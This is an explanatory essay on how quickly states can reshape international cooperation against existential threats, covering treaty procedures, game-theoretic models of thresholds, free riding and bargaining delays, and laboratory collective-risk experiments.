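# Reshaping international cooperation quickly to avert an existential threat: feasibility and risks

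## What it means to reshape cooperation on short notice

Countries usually build joint arrangements slowly. They negotiate for years, approve the result country by country, and revise it once they have seen how it works. Reshaping international cooperation on short notice means deliberately bringing more countries into joint action, or having them accept tighter commitments, within weeks or months because a danger is too urgent for the usual process. When the danger is to humanity's survival, the main questions are whether governments can act in time and what harm might follow, since authority granted in a hurry can outlast the emergency or be used for other ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future technologies could make much stronger global governance necessary, which makes the possible harm as pressing a concern as feasibility.

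An *existential threat* is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy most of its future prospects, such as an engineered virus that spreads worldwide before anyone falls ill and then kills nearly everyone who carries it. This definition is close to the one in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Finland's foreign ministry funded. A catastrophe that some people survive still counts as existential if they can never rebuild. The report also lists global totalitarianism among the leading risks, so an emergency response that concentrated power badly enough could itself cause an existential catastrophe.

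*Notice time* is the time between when people recognise a threat and the last moment they can avert it. For example, if governments were cooling the planet with a thick layer of particles in the upper atmosphere and the spraying suddenly stopped, they would have a few months to resume it before very rapid warming set in.

*Breadth* is how many of the actors who matter take part in an arrangement. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was broad in this sense when it came into force in 1989. Its members were only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited (Gilligan 2004, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*).

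*Depth* is how far an arrangement makes its members act differently from how they would have acted without it. A treaty that makes a government close a laboratory it wanted to keep is deep, and one that makes it publish figures it already publishes has no depth at all. The definition comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

*Delegation* means giving an international body power to decide, inspect or enforce on its members' behalf. States did this when they let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons send inspectors into their chemical plants. Bradley and Kelley's *The Concept of International Delegation* also treats delegation as a grant of authority.

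### Where the time goes in an ordinary treaty

A treaty normally passes through negotiation, adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for these stages.

Negotiation produces a draft. Adoption fixes its wording and requires the consent of every state that helped to draw it up or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote of the states present unless they choose another rule. Adoption doesn't oblige any state to join the treaty. Signing usually signals support and obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries first requires parliament's approval. The treaty enters into force on the date or under the conditions set in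 its text. If the text sets none, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented, so the date depends on the slowest state.

The Vienna Convention's own history shows how long this process can take. The United Nations Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* traces a single article through sixteen years of drafting, from 1950 to 1966, in the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, then through the General Assembly and a conference that met in 1968 and 1969. The Assembly called that conference in December 1966 (United Nations, 2008), and the text was finished about two and a half years later, in May 1969. It came into force in January 1980, after more than ten and a half years of waiting for enough states to consent. Nobody was in a hurry, because the convention mostly wrote down and tidied existing practice, and a few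 more years of delay would not have caused a disaster. Its dates show which stages can take a long time, but they are weak evidence of how fast frightened governments could move.

International law requires almost none of this delay. Under the Vienna Convention, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can conclude a treaty without special authorisation. Signature alone can bind a state if the negotiators agree that it should, and they can have the treaty enter into force the same day. A few ministers could therefore legally negotiate a treaty and bring it into force within a day. Governments have never moved that quickly on anything important, though they did conclude two conventions on nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The delay comes from bargaining over who gives up what, and then from getting approval at home.

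Skipping domestic approval is also risky. A state normally cannot escape a treaty by arguing that its leader broke domestic rules in consenting to it, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A panicked leader may therefore commit a country to a treaty its parliament never saw, and that commitment may well be binding.

### Faster routes

The quickest option is for an existing international body to use powers it already has, which requires no new agreement. States did the bargaining when they founded the body, so it can act on the day the threat appears. However, it covers only its existing members and can do only what its founders thought to allow. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, surveyed what such bodies can do and found their capacities uneven. For asteroids, an international warning network tracks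 dangerous objects and a group of space agencies plans how to deflect them. For chemical weapons, an organisation of around 500 staff runs a system of inspections. The treaty against biological weapons has a support unit of three people and no inspections, although an engineered pathogen is far more likely to cause extinction than a nerve agent. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophes, or to foresee them.

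Amending an existing agreement is slower, but it spares governments from having to recruit members, set up a secretariat and agree on terms from scratch. The main drawback is narrower coverage. Unless the original treaty provides otherwise, every party has the right to join the negotiation, and an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so the members who most need to change can carry on under the old text. Two or more parties may also tighten the rules between themselves, as long as they leave the others' rights intact and do not undermine the treaty's purpose. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can be extended to new kinds of weapon through added protocols. States tried to use this procedure for autonomous weapons, but at the time of Rhodes and Kemp's survey the talks had produced nothing because the great powers lacked interest.

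Provisional application allows governments to carry out a treaty, or part of one, before it formally enters into force. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) lists urgency among the reasons for doing so. The United Kingdom and the European Union signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began to apply it on 1 January 2021. Provisional application does not shorten negotiation, which in this case had taken months. West African states routinely provide for it, as they did in 48 of the 59 treaties they concluded through their regional community. It can also allow inspections to start early, because a treaty's monitoring body can begin work while ratification continues.

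A provisional obligation is as binding as any other while it lasts, but it is easier to end. A state can normally end it by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty, whereas withdrawing from a treaty with no exit clause requires showing that the treaty allows withdrawal and then giving twelve months' notice. Provisional application is also voluntary, and the International Law Commission insists that states cannot use it to bypass domestic procedures, so it does not help a country whose constitution forbids it. Syria once declared on its own initiative that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. The convention has no clause for this, but the other parties did not object. The commission's guide sets a stricter standard, under which they would have to accept such a declaration expressly.

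A binding decision of the UN Security Council can be fast and, in principle, universal. Once the Council finds a threat to international peace, nine of its fifteen members can impose duties on every UN member without ratification, provided that none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) casts a veto. Those duties override conflicting treaties. The Council used this power like a legislature in Resolution 1373, on the financing of terrorism, and again in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which Rhodes and Kemp list among the rules meant to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from non-state actors. Neither resolution targeted the permanent members. If a danger comes from one of the five, that state can block the decision alone. Depth is also limited, because although the Council can order a government to pass laws and police its laboratories,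 it has no civil service in each country to do the work if the government delays.

Leaders can also make a political pledge, which has no legal force, needs no parliament and can be agreed in a telephone call. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments often prefer such softer commitments, with looser wording, weaker obligation or less delegation, to binding law with an outside judge. A pledge can still bring a large change in behaviour. From 1958 to 1961 the nuclear powers of the time observed a moratorium on nuclear tests, even though they were in an arms race. But a pledge is less likely to last. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of great-power nuclear cooperation by the American research organisation CNA, describes the moratorium as the case that partly succeeded and then failed.

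### Three tests of feasibility

Fast cooperation is feasible only if an arrangement can pass three tests. Governments must reach agreement within the notice time (the timing test), the agreement must include every actor whose defection would be fatal (the breadth test), and it must change behaviour enough to avert the threat (the depth test).

The deadline for reshaping cooperation is the last date on which a changed policy would still help, and it can pass long before the damage is visible. The Global Priorities Project estimates the lag between carbon dioxide emissions and the resulting warming at 25 to 50 years. If governments waited until the heat was unbearable, they would be decades too late even if they then agreed on emission cuts within a week.

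How broad an agreement must be depends on the threat. One powerful country might deflect an asteroid by itself, while preventing nuclear war takes most or all of the world's nations. Even a global problem rarely requires everyone to take part, since many countries contribute negligibly to it, as Gilligan points out for the ozone layer. An agreement covering 82 percent of ozone-destroying chemicals, the figure he gives, deals with most of that problem, but one covering the same share of the laboratories able to build an extinction-level pathogen may barely reduce the threat. The number of actors who matter can also grow during the negotiations, because the relevant biotechnology is getting cheaper and more people could misuse it as a result.

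A *holdout*, a state or company that refuses to join but whose participation is necessary, is a much bigger problem here than in ordinary diplomacy. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, and a treaty signed under an unlawful threat of force is void. Negotiators are left with persuasion, payment and pressure short of war, which all tend to be slow.

Depth is the easiest of the three to overestimate, because governments mostly keep the treaties they sign. Downs and colleagues explain that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because most treaties states choose to sign ask for only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, so high compliance with shallow ones doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. In the paper's worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating by raising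 tariffs again. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, and even the threat of permanent punishment sustains a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The numbers are specific to the example, but the need for stronger enforcement is a problem in an emergency. If the forbidden act could end the world, nobody can sensibly punish a cheat by committing it too, so the enforcers need some other penalty ready in advance.

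Breadth and depth may also conflict. The same three scholars argued in 1998 that an organisation that starts with a few keen members tends to end up deeper than one that admits everybody, because reluctant members lower the common standard. Gilligan showed that this conclusion depends on the assumption that all members must adopt an identical policy. If each country can take on a different level of obligation, as under the Montreal Protocol, a broad agreement can be as deep as a narrow one or deeper. This is encouraging for threats that countries can reduce by degrees, but it helps less where safety requires a flat ban, because a ban imposes the same policy on the most reluctant country as on the keenest.

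### Why existential threats are unusual

Governments normally learn to cooperate better from their failures. For example, an epidemic exposes a gap in the rules for reporting disease, and governments fix the rules before the next one. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to fix the rules. The arrangement therefore has to be good enough the first time, which is difficult if diplomats have only six weeks to put it together.

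There is also no earlier case to copy. The Global Priorities Project notes that no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, and that humanity has no track record with the risks that new technologies create. Any historical evidence on fast cooperation has to come from smaller dangers, such as wars, epidemics, financial crashes and the ozone hole, and it may or may not apply to an existential threat. Fear of extinction might focus people's attention as nothing has before, or an unprecedented danger might seem unreal to politicians. The Project suspects the latter, since people tend to judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example.

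Governments may also lack proof of the threat. A pathogen with a long delay before symptoms is dangerous because nobody would notice it in time. Lesser dangers often come with a *warning shot*, an event short of global catastrophe that makes the larger danger visible, but some existential threats would either kill everyone or do no harm, leaving no smaller disaster to learn from. The strength of the evidence varies widely between threats. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and by 2017 they had found about 94 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, so a government facing that threat could be nearly certain of it. A government facing a threat from an untried technology might have only experts' disputed forecasts.

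Waiting for proof of a threat may leave governments too little time to avert it, but acting without proof means they will sometimes respond to a false alarm. If states give up a technology or hand new powers to an international body and no disaster follows, they may never know whether they prevented one or the danger was never real.

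## What game theory predicts about states facing a shared catastrophe

Governments that agree a danger is real may still fail to avert it, because each benefits from the others' efforts even if it makes none itself. Economists call this *free riding*. A government can free-ride by staying out of a treaty, joining and later leaving, or staying in and cheating. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* treats these as separate problems, each needing its own incentive.

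Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can estimate how much is lost when countries act separately. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) starts from a standard model in which each unit of emissions cut by any country benefits all countries equally, while a country's own costs rise with the square of its cuts. With twenty countries, a benefit of 1 per unit to each, and a cost of q²/2 for cutting q units, a country acting alone stops at 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gains. If all twenty acted for the common good, each would cut 20 units, for a total of 400, compared with 20 when each acts alone.

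A treaty helps only a little. No world government can force countries to stay in one, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving. In this model, a country in a treaty of four would get 24 by staying and 25.5 by leaving, so the largest treaty that lasts has three members. It raises total cuts from 20 to 26. The remaining members can punish a country that leaves only by reducing their own cuts, which, as *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* points out, hurts them too. The countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by holding back, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none of them did.

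### When everyone knows the threshold

The incentives change if there is a *threshold*, a level of joint effort below which the catastrophe happens. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten states 20 billion dollars. Each can pay 5 billion towards prevention, which requires all ten payments. If nine pay, the tenth would save 5 billion by refusing but lose 20 billion, so it pays too. Nobody has to police the agreement. In Barrett's phrase, "nature herself enforces" it, because any refusal brings on the disaster.

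Universal refusal is also stable. If a state expects even one other to refuse, its own 5 billion achieves nothing and it may as well keep the money. Game theorists call this a *coordination game* because there is more than one stable outcome and everyone prefers the same one, but they have to reach it together. Treaties are good at solving this problem because they set what each state must pay and give it grounds for expecting the rest to pay too.

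Each state needs strong grounds for expecting the others to contribute. If a state thinks each of the other nine will independently contribute with probability p, contributing is worthwhile for it only when p⁹ × 20 exceeds 5, which requires p to be above about 86 percent. With a hundred states, the figure is nearly 99 percent. Modest mutual suspicion could therefore cause an agreement to fail even if every government wants it.

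Cooperation is harder in Barrett's own model than in the ten-state example, because cutting emissions brings gradual benefits as well as preventing catastrophe. In his example, twenty countries avert catastrophe if their cuts total at least 600. Doing so is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cause each country a loss of at least 50, but each country will do its share unprompted only if the loss is at least 421. Between those two values, a country does better by defecting, since it still gets the gradual benefits of the others' cuts. The gap would vanish if effort did nothing except prevent the catastrophe. That is mildly encouraging for emergency measures such as shutting a dangerous laboratory, which often have little other benefit.

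A treaty can also discourage desertion even when the remaining members could cover the shortfall. Barrett shows this for a game in which six players hold 40 euros each and must raise 120 between them, or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they have left. Under the treaty, each player contributes 20. If one player leaves, the other five reduce their combined contribution to 84, leaving the deserter to pay the remaining 36. Paying is just worthwhile for the deserter, who ends up with 4 euros instead of 20.

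This only works if the deserter believes the five will stop at 84. Barrett relies here on the custom that treaties are binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* also relies on it, and concedes that its scheme would be "cheap talk" if countries could freely go back on their promises. With human survival at stake, a deserter could reasonably doubt that the five governments would leave the gap open to punish it.

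### When nobody knows the threshold

Now suppose nobody knows how much effort is enough, and each refusal adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A state that refuses saves 5 billion and adds only 2 billion to its own expected loss, a tenth of the 20 billion it would lose in a disaster, so it refuses. The other nine reason the same way, the disaster becomes certain, and each state loses 20 billion after saving 5 billion. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, because each refusal does 20 billion of expected harm across the ten states, but the refusing state counts only its own 2 billion.

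Even slight uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe can prevent countries from coordinating. In Barrett's model, countries that know the threshold is 600 will coordinate once the loss to each reaches 421. If they know only that it lies between 590 and 610, the loss must reach 8,703 before they will voluntarily eliminate the risk, although doing so is worthwhile for the group as a whole from 55 upwards. He also thinks his assumption that every value in the range is equally likely is unusually favourable to coordination. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect, because governments that are neutral about risk can use the average. Laboratory games in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* gave similar results.

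This problem might not arise with an existential threat, because the loss would be so large. If the loss in the ten-state example is 200 instead of 20, each refusal raises the refuser's expected loss by 20 and saves it only 5, so paying is rational again. Barrett discusses an extreme version of this argument, drawn from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic risk. If there is no limit to how bad it is to lose everything, every country should put its economy on a war footing against the danger, whether or not others do. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this assumption implies that a life has infinite value, and people plainly don't behave as if that were true.

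A large enough loss, even a finite one, removes the incentive to free-ride only for a state that believes the estimate. A government that sees a one-in-five chance that the warning is correct, and otherwise expects no loss, expects to lose 40 rather than 200. Refusing then raises its expected loss by 4 but saves it 5. It will contribute only if it puts the chance above one in four. For an untried technology, this doubt may be the main obstacle, because a sceptical government will free-ride for the same reasons as a cynical one.

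Better science would help, and Barrett mentions research on early-warning signals, such as a system recovering more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. These signals can miss real thresholds and indicate ones that don't exist. They also appear only when the threshold is close, by which time prevention may cost far more. If each state's payment had risen from 5 to 25 while governments waited, they would no longer pay even to avoid a loss of 200.

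### Whose effort decides the outcome

The benefit of cutting carbon emissions depends on the total cut across all countries, so a tonne cut in one country does as much good as a tonne cut in another. This tempts states to free ride, but it also means that others can make up for a missing contributor by cutting more.

Protection against other dangers depends on the least careful state. If a single laboratory could release an extinction-level pathogen, extra precautions in nine countries would not make up for carelessness in the tenth. States are less tempted to free-ride, because nobody else's effort can replace their own, but a single failure is enough to cause the catastrophe. If the tenth state simply cannot afford its 5 billion, the other nine could cover it for about 0.56 billion each. A state that holds out can demand much more, because the other nine together stand to gain 135 billion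 (15 billion each) from an agreement that needs its signature.

Sometimes one capable state can avert the catastrophe alone, for example by deflecting an asteroid. If deflection costs 50 billion and the state would lose 60 billion in the impact, it will pay the full cost without a treaty. If there are several such states, each may wait for another to go first, which wastes warning time. A state that can act alone can also do so when others think it reckless, for instance by cooling the planet artificially. The others then need to cooperate to restrain it.

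Governments have some choice about how many states their response depends on. A ban on dangerous pathogen research depends on the least careful country, while one excellent laboratory may be enough to develop a vaccine. When time is short, there is a strong case for starting with measures that need only a few states, even if a universal measure would be better in the long run.

### Breadth against depth

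Where many states do have to take part, governments must decide whether to start with all of them or only the keenest. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for starting with the keenest because of how members would vote. Gilligan illustrates their argument with eleven states ranked from most to least keen on cutting pollution. The members choose one binding limit by majority vote, so the middle member's preferred limit wins. That member is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five keenest do, and the third state prefers a much stricter limit. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept that limit.

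Gilligan objected to the single limit for all countries. If two committed countries are cleaning up a shared sea and a third is reluctant, letting the first two pollute more does not make the agreement more attractive to the third, which wants permission to pollute a good deal itself. All three do better if the first two accept strict limits and the third accepts a looser one that is still below its previous emissions.

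To prove the point, he modelled a state that proposes a separate limit for each country it invites, with each limit just generous enough that the country joins and complies. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to 3.47, and adding the fifth reduces it to 2.18. The fifth cuts only to 1.34, but the proposer can use that concession to get three of the others to cut from 0.33 each to 0.11.

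The proof assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. The fifth state would be better off outside, enjoying the others' cuts, and it joins only because its refusal would block the treaty. But in an emergency, with a deadline approaching, the other four might go ahead without it, and if it expects them to, it has no reason to sign. Gilligan acknowledges the assumption that all must accept as a limitation.

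An emergency ban rules out separate limits anyway. But starting with the most willing states achieves little if the dangerous laboratory is in the most reluctant one, and waiting for that state to agree could take years. Settling for a weaker agreement may not work either, because an agreement that falls short of a threshold may prevent nothing. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep, long-lived ones, but it models a good that members build up over time, such as progress against climate change, where each contribution helps.

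A more promising approach is to keep the ban identical and vary what each state gets for accepting it. Thompson and Verdier analyse the trade-off in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A single offer to every state has to satisfy the most reluctant one, so it gives the others more than they need to accept. Separate offers avoid this excess but require more negotiations. A hundred countries bargaining in pairs would need 4,950 negotiations.

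Thompson and Verdier's solution is to combine a general treaty with side deals. Suppose nine states would join for a payment of 1 each and a tenth would need 10. Making all ten the same offer would cost 100, because each would have to receive 10. A general treaty paying 1 to each of the nine, with a side deal worth 10 for the tenth, would cost 19 and take only two negotiations. The nuclear non-proliferation regime combines a general treaty with separate American security guarantees for some countries. Thompson and Verdier add that organisers will often do best to leave out the states that need the largest payments, but that isn't possible for a ban that every state must join.

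Penalties for staying out can also help. The members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to restrict trade with outsiders, which Barrett thinks helped turn protecting the ozone layer from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar climate proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, under which members would give one another trade benefits unavailable to outsiders. In the ten-state example with an uncertain threshold, refusing saves 5 and costs 2. If each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider another 0.5, staying out is still better when there are fewer than six members, but joining is better for every remaining state once there are seven. An emergency coalition may therefore need to start with a core of large trading powers that are willing to bear the lost trade themselves.

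### Holding out against a deadline

States that all want an agreement can still lose months arguing over its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combines this bargaining and the later problem of cheating in one model. Two states first choose between two possible deals. Each prefers a different one and holds out in the hope that the other will give way, though both are worse off without an agreement. Once one concedes, a second phase begins in which each is repeatedly tempted to break the deal.

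The two phases pull in opposite directions. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating is unattractive because it forfeits years of benefits. But the terms will also apply for all those years, so they are worth fighting over. In the slowest outcome of the model, the average delay before agreement is

(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

where x − y is the gap between the better and the worse deal, r is the rate at which leaders discount future years, and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement. With a gap of 1, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 percent, the average delay is one year. If the costs rise to 50 each, it falls to about five weeks. Fear should therefore speed things up, provided both sides feel it.

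Fearon also finds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperating will soon disappear, as when central banks step in together to steady a currency. An emergency agreement may still come slowly if it is meant to last. Governments with six weeks to sign a fifty-year ban have as much reason to bargain hard over its terms as they would over any other fifty-year treaty. A temporary arrangement lowers the stakes and should be easier to reach, but the parties have to replace it before it runs out, while the danger is still there.

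Trade talks suggest that deadlines work when the parties believe nobody can move them. Negotiators set themselves deadlines in the rounds held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main world trade treaty, but these had almost no effect. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the same kind of deadline passed three times without a deal, as the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

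A physical deadline ought to be the most convincing kind, since no legislature can extend it. But the Kennedy Round also suggests that the concessions will come at the last minute, which leaves no time to send inspectors or carry out the agreement. Usually nobody will know the exact date. Suppose holding out could win a state terms worth an extra 10, and each week of delay carries a 1 percent chance of being too late. A government that puts the loss from the catastrophe at 200 risks 2 a week, so it will wait only if it thinks its rival has at least a 20 percent chance of giving way that week. A government that puts the loss at 20 risks only 0.2 a week, so it will wait for a 2 percent chance.

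The less frightened government tends to get better terms, as in Fearon's model, where the state with less to lose from having no agreement holds out longer. Every government therefore has a reason to hide its fear. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) describes bargainers as each acting with a view to the expectations they create, and here each government wants the others to believe it can live without a deal. Such bluffing is especially harmful before a shared catastrophe, because coordination depends on governments' confidence that the others will contribute their share. A government that pretends to doubt the danger to get better terms also gives the others reason to doubt that it will contribute.

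Talk alone won't show whether a state is bluffing. In a version of the model where each state knows only its own losses from delay, states reveal those losses by how long they hold out. If losses lie between 1 and 2 and the discount rate is 10 percent, a state with losses of 2 concedes at once, while one with losses of 1.5 can hold out for four years. When delay is very harmful, a shorter refusal may be enough to show resolve, so a severe danger could expose bluffs quickly. But proving resolve this way puts everyone's survival at risk. Governments have reasoned like this before. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued in a memo that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out in a costly arms race.

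These predictions are less certain than the formulas make them seem. Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and he acknowledges that in models where states can compromise between the two and know each other's interests, they usually agree at once. When states have private information, the results vary, and long standoffs remain possible. A government that wants a quick agreement should therefore offer many ways to divide the burden, since a choice between two packages is likely to cause the longest delays.

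### Keeping promises when power is shifting

A quick signature can also be a bad sign. Leaders who care little about future years will sign sooner, because the long-term terms matter less to them, and they will cheat sooner for the same reason. In Fearon's model, states punish cheating by ending cooperation for good, and a deal holds only if inspectors can catch a cheat soon enough. For each state the condition is

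r × Δ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

where Δ is the time cheating goes undetected, a is what a state gains per year by cheating, z is its yearly benefit from the deal and c is the yearly cost of a breakdown. Take a = 10, z = 0.5 and c = 1. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, inspectors have almost eighteen months to notice. For a government so anxious about the coming year that it discounts at 100 percent, they have less than eight weeks. An emergency agreement may need its best inspections at the very beginning, when it is least likely to have them.

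If the parties think cheating would go unnoticed, they have little reason to negotiate seriously. Fearon expects them to issue vague declarations instead, or to discuss how to make monitoring possible. An early agreement on inspection methods might therefore do more good than a sweeping promise to stop.

Promises are hardest to trust when an agreement changes who is stronger. Suppose two rivals are developing a technology that carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 200. Stopping is therefore worth 20 to each. But the leading state expects its rival to use the pause to catch up and then extract concessions worth 25, so it refuses. The rival could promise not to demand those concessions, but the former leader could not enforce that promise once the balance had shifted.

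International relations scholars call this fear the relative-gains problem, and Fearon classes it as a failure of commitment, separate from bargaining over terms. He finds little evidence of it in studies of trade disputes between the United States and Europe or Japan, where governments mostly seem to have been holding out for a better deal. This is only mildly reassuring, because those governments were allies with little reason to fear military threats from one another. The problem is much more plausible between rivals racing to build a weapon, or a technology they think could be decisive.

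The leading state would accept the pause despite the later concessions if it thought the danger was great enough. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, for example, stopping would be worth 30 to it. Compensation can also work if the rival can immediately hand over something worth more than 5. Otherwise, the two states can move in small steps, none of which shifts the balance far enough to be worth exploiting, but they have to check each step before taking the next, and they may not have enough time.

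## Laboratory games and crisis exercises

Formal models assume that states calculate the value of each choice and expect other states to do the same. To test whether people behave this way, researchers have paid volunteers to play small games that can end in a simulated catastrophe. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a version that many later experiments adapt.

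Each player starts with 40 euros and the group must raise 120, as in the six-player game that Barrett used to illustrate a treaty. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. An equal share is 2 euros a round, or 20 in all. If the group reaches the target, the players keep whatever they have not paid in, and the researchers spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group falls short, its players lose all their remaining money with a probability of 90 percent in some groups, 50 percent in others and 10 percent in the rest.

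Cooperation has a clearly higher expected payoff only at the highest risk. A player who pays an equal share in a successful group ends with 20 euros. If nobody pays, each player ends with an average of 4 euros at 90 percent risk, 20 at 50 percent and 36 at 10 percent. Most groups failed, and even at 90 percent only about half reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. The failures at 90 percent are the worrying ones, because those players faced a large and nearly certain loss and knew exactly how to prevent it. Unlike governments, however, they could not talk to one another.

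### Negotiating with and without a known threshold

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg added a round of negotiation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, in which 400 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost 15 euros. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost 6 euros. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

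Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. The other two failed because a single player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain, with a spinning wheel setting it somewhere between 10 and 20 euros. But when the wheel set the threshold, somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, no group bought enough to guarantee its safety, and nine of the ten bought so few that catastrophe was certain.

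Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets on average (166 chips, against 152) and pledged slightly more per player, but then bought about half as many chips as the groups that knew it. Many players said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. Ambitious pledges at an emergency summit could therefore be a poor guide to what governments will do if those governments don't know how much effort is enough.

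How precise does that knowledge have to be? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated the answer for the same game and then tested it. A 1-euro chip returns 5 cents to its buyer, so it really costs 95 cents. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, and the other players are doing their share, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w. That is worth 15/w euros to the buyer. Buying pays only if

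15 / w ≥ 0.95

which means the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Cooperation should survive a range of 145 to 155 and fail at 140 to 160.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

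The drop from eight groups to four could be due to chance, and the six groups that fell short in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30 percent probability of escaping. The collapse at 140–160 is much harder to attribute to chance. The figures in the first and last rows match those in the 2012 paper, including the one group that reduced its risk by 7 percentage points, so the two papers probably share those groups and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

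As in the ten-state example, a much larger loss would restore the incentive to contribute. If the loss were 100 euros instead of 15, buying chips would be worthwhile for any range up to about 105 chips wide, including the 100–200 range, where every group failed. These experiments did not test a loss that large. They also gave each player a separate 20 euros so that nobody could lose their own money, which was a reasonable protection for students but meant that none of them faced anything close to ruin.

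Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran an independent test in Australia, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They recruited 240 people at a university to play the six-player game over ten rounds. Each player had 40 dollars and made pledges before rounds one and six. A group that fell short of the target lost 90 percent of its remaining money. When groups knew the target was 120 dollars, nine of ten reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars, three of ten raised at least 120 dollars.

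Two further sets of groups began with the wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to between 84 and 156 dollars made little difference, and four of ten groups raised 120 dollars. When the range narrowed to between 108 and 132 dollars, contributions jumped in the next round, and seven of ten groups raised 120 dollars. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three is not statistically significant, though the rise in second-half contributions is. Only two of these ten groups raised the 132 dollars that would have made them completely safe, which would have cost each player just 22 dollars.

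This gives modest support to the hope that a late scientific breakthrough will bring governments together. However, these groups had been paying in from the start. Six players giving the maximum of 4 dollars for five rounds can raise only 120 dollars, so a group that had paid nothing before the warning could not have reached 132. Real early warnings also come with errors, while these players could trust the range on their screens.

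### Who pays, and who benefits later

Bargaining is easy when players are equal and an equal split is the obvious choice. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) made it harder by making some players richer than others. The computer chose everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In half the groups, each player paid 2 euros a round. In the rest, three "poor" players paid 4 euros a round and three "rich" players paid nothing, so when players began choosing their own contributions, the rich had 40 euros and the poor had 28. The target was again 120 euros, and the risk of loss was 50 percent.

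Five of ten equal groups succeeded, but only two of ten unequal ones did. When players could announce their planned contributions twice during the game, success rose to seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups. Players mostly kept these nonbinding promises. With ten groups in each condition, the rise from two to six is only weak statistical evidence, but it fits the idea that communication helps when players know the target.

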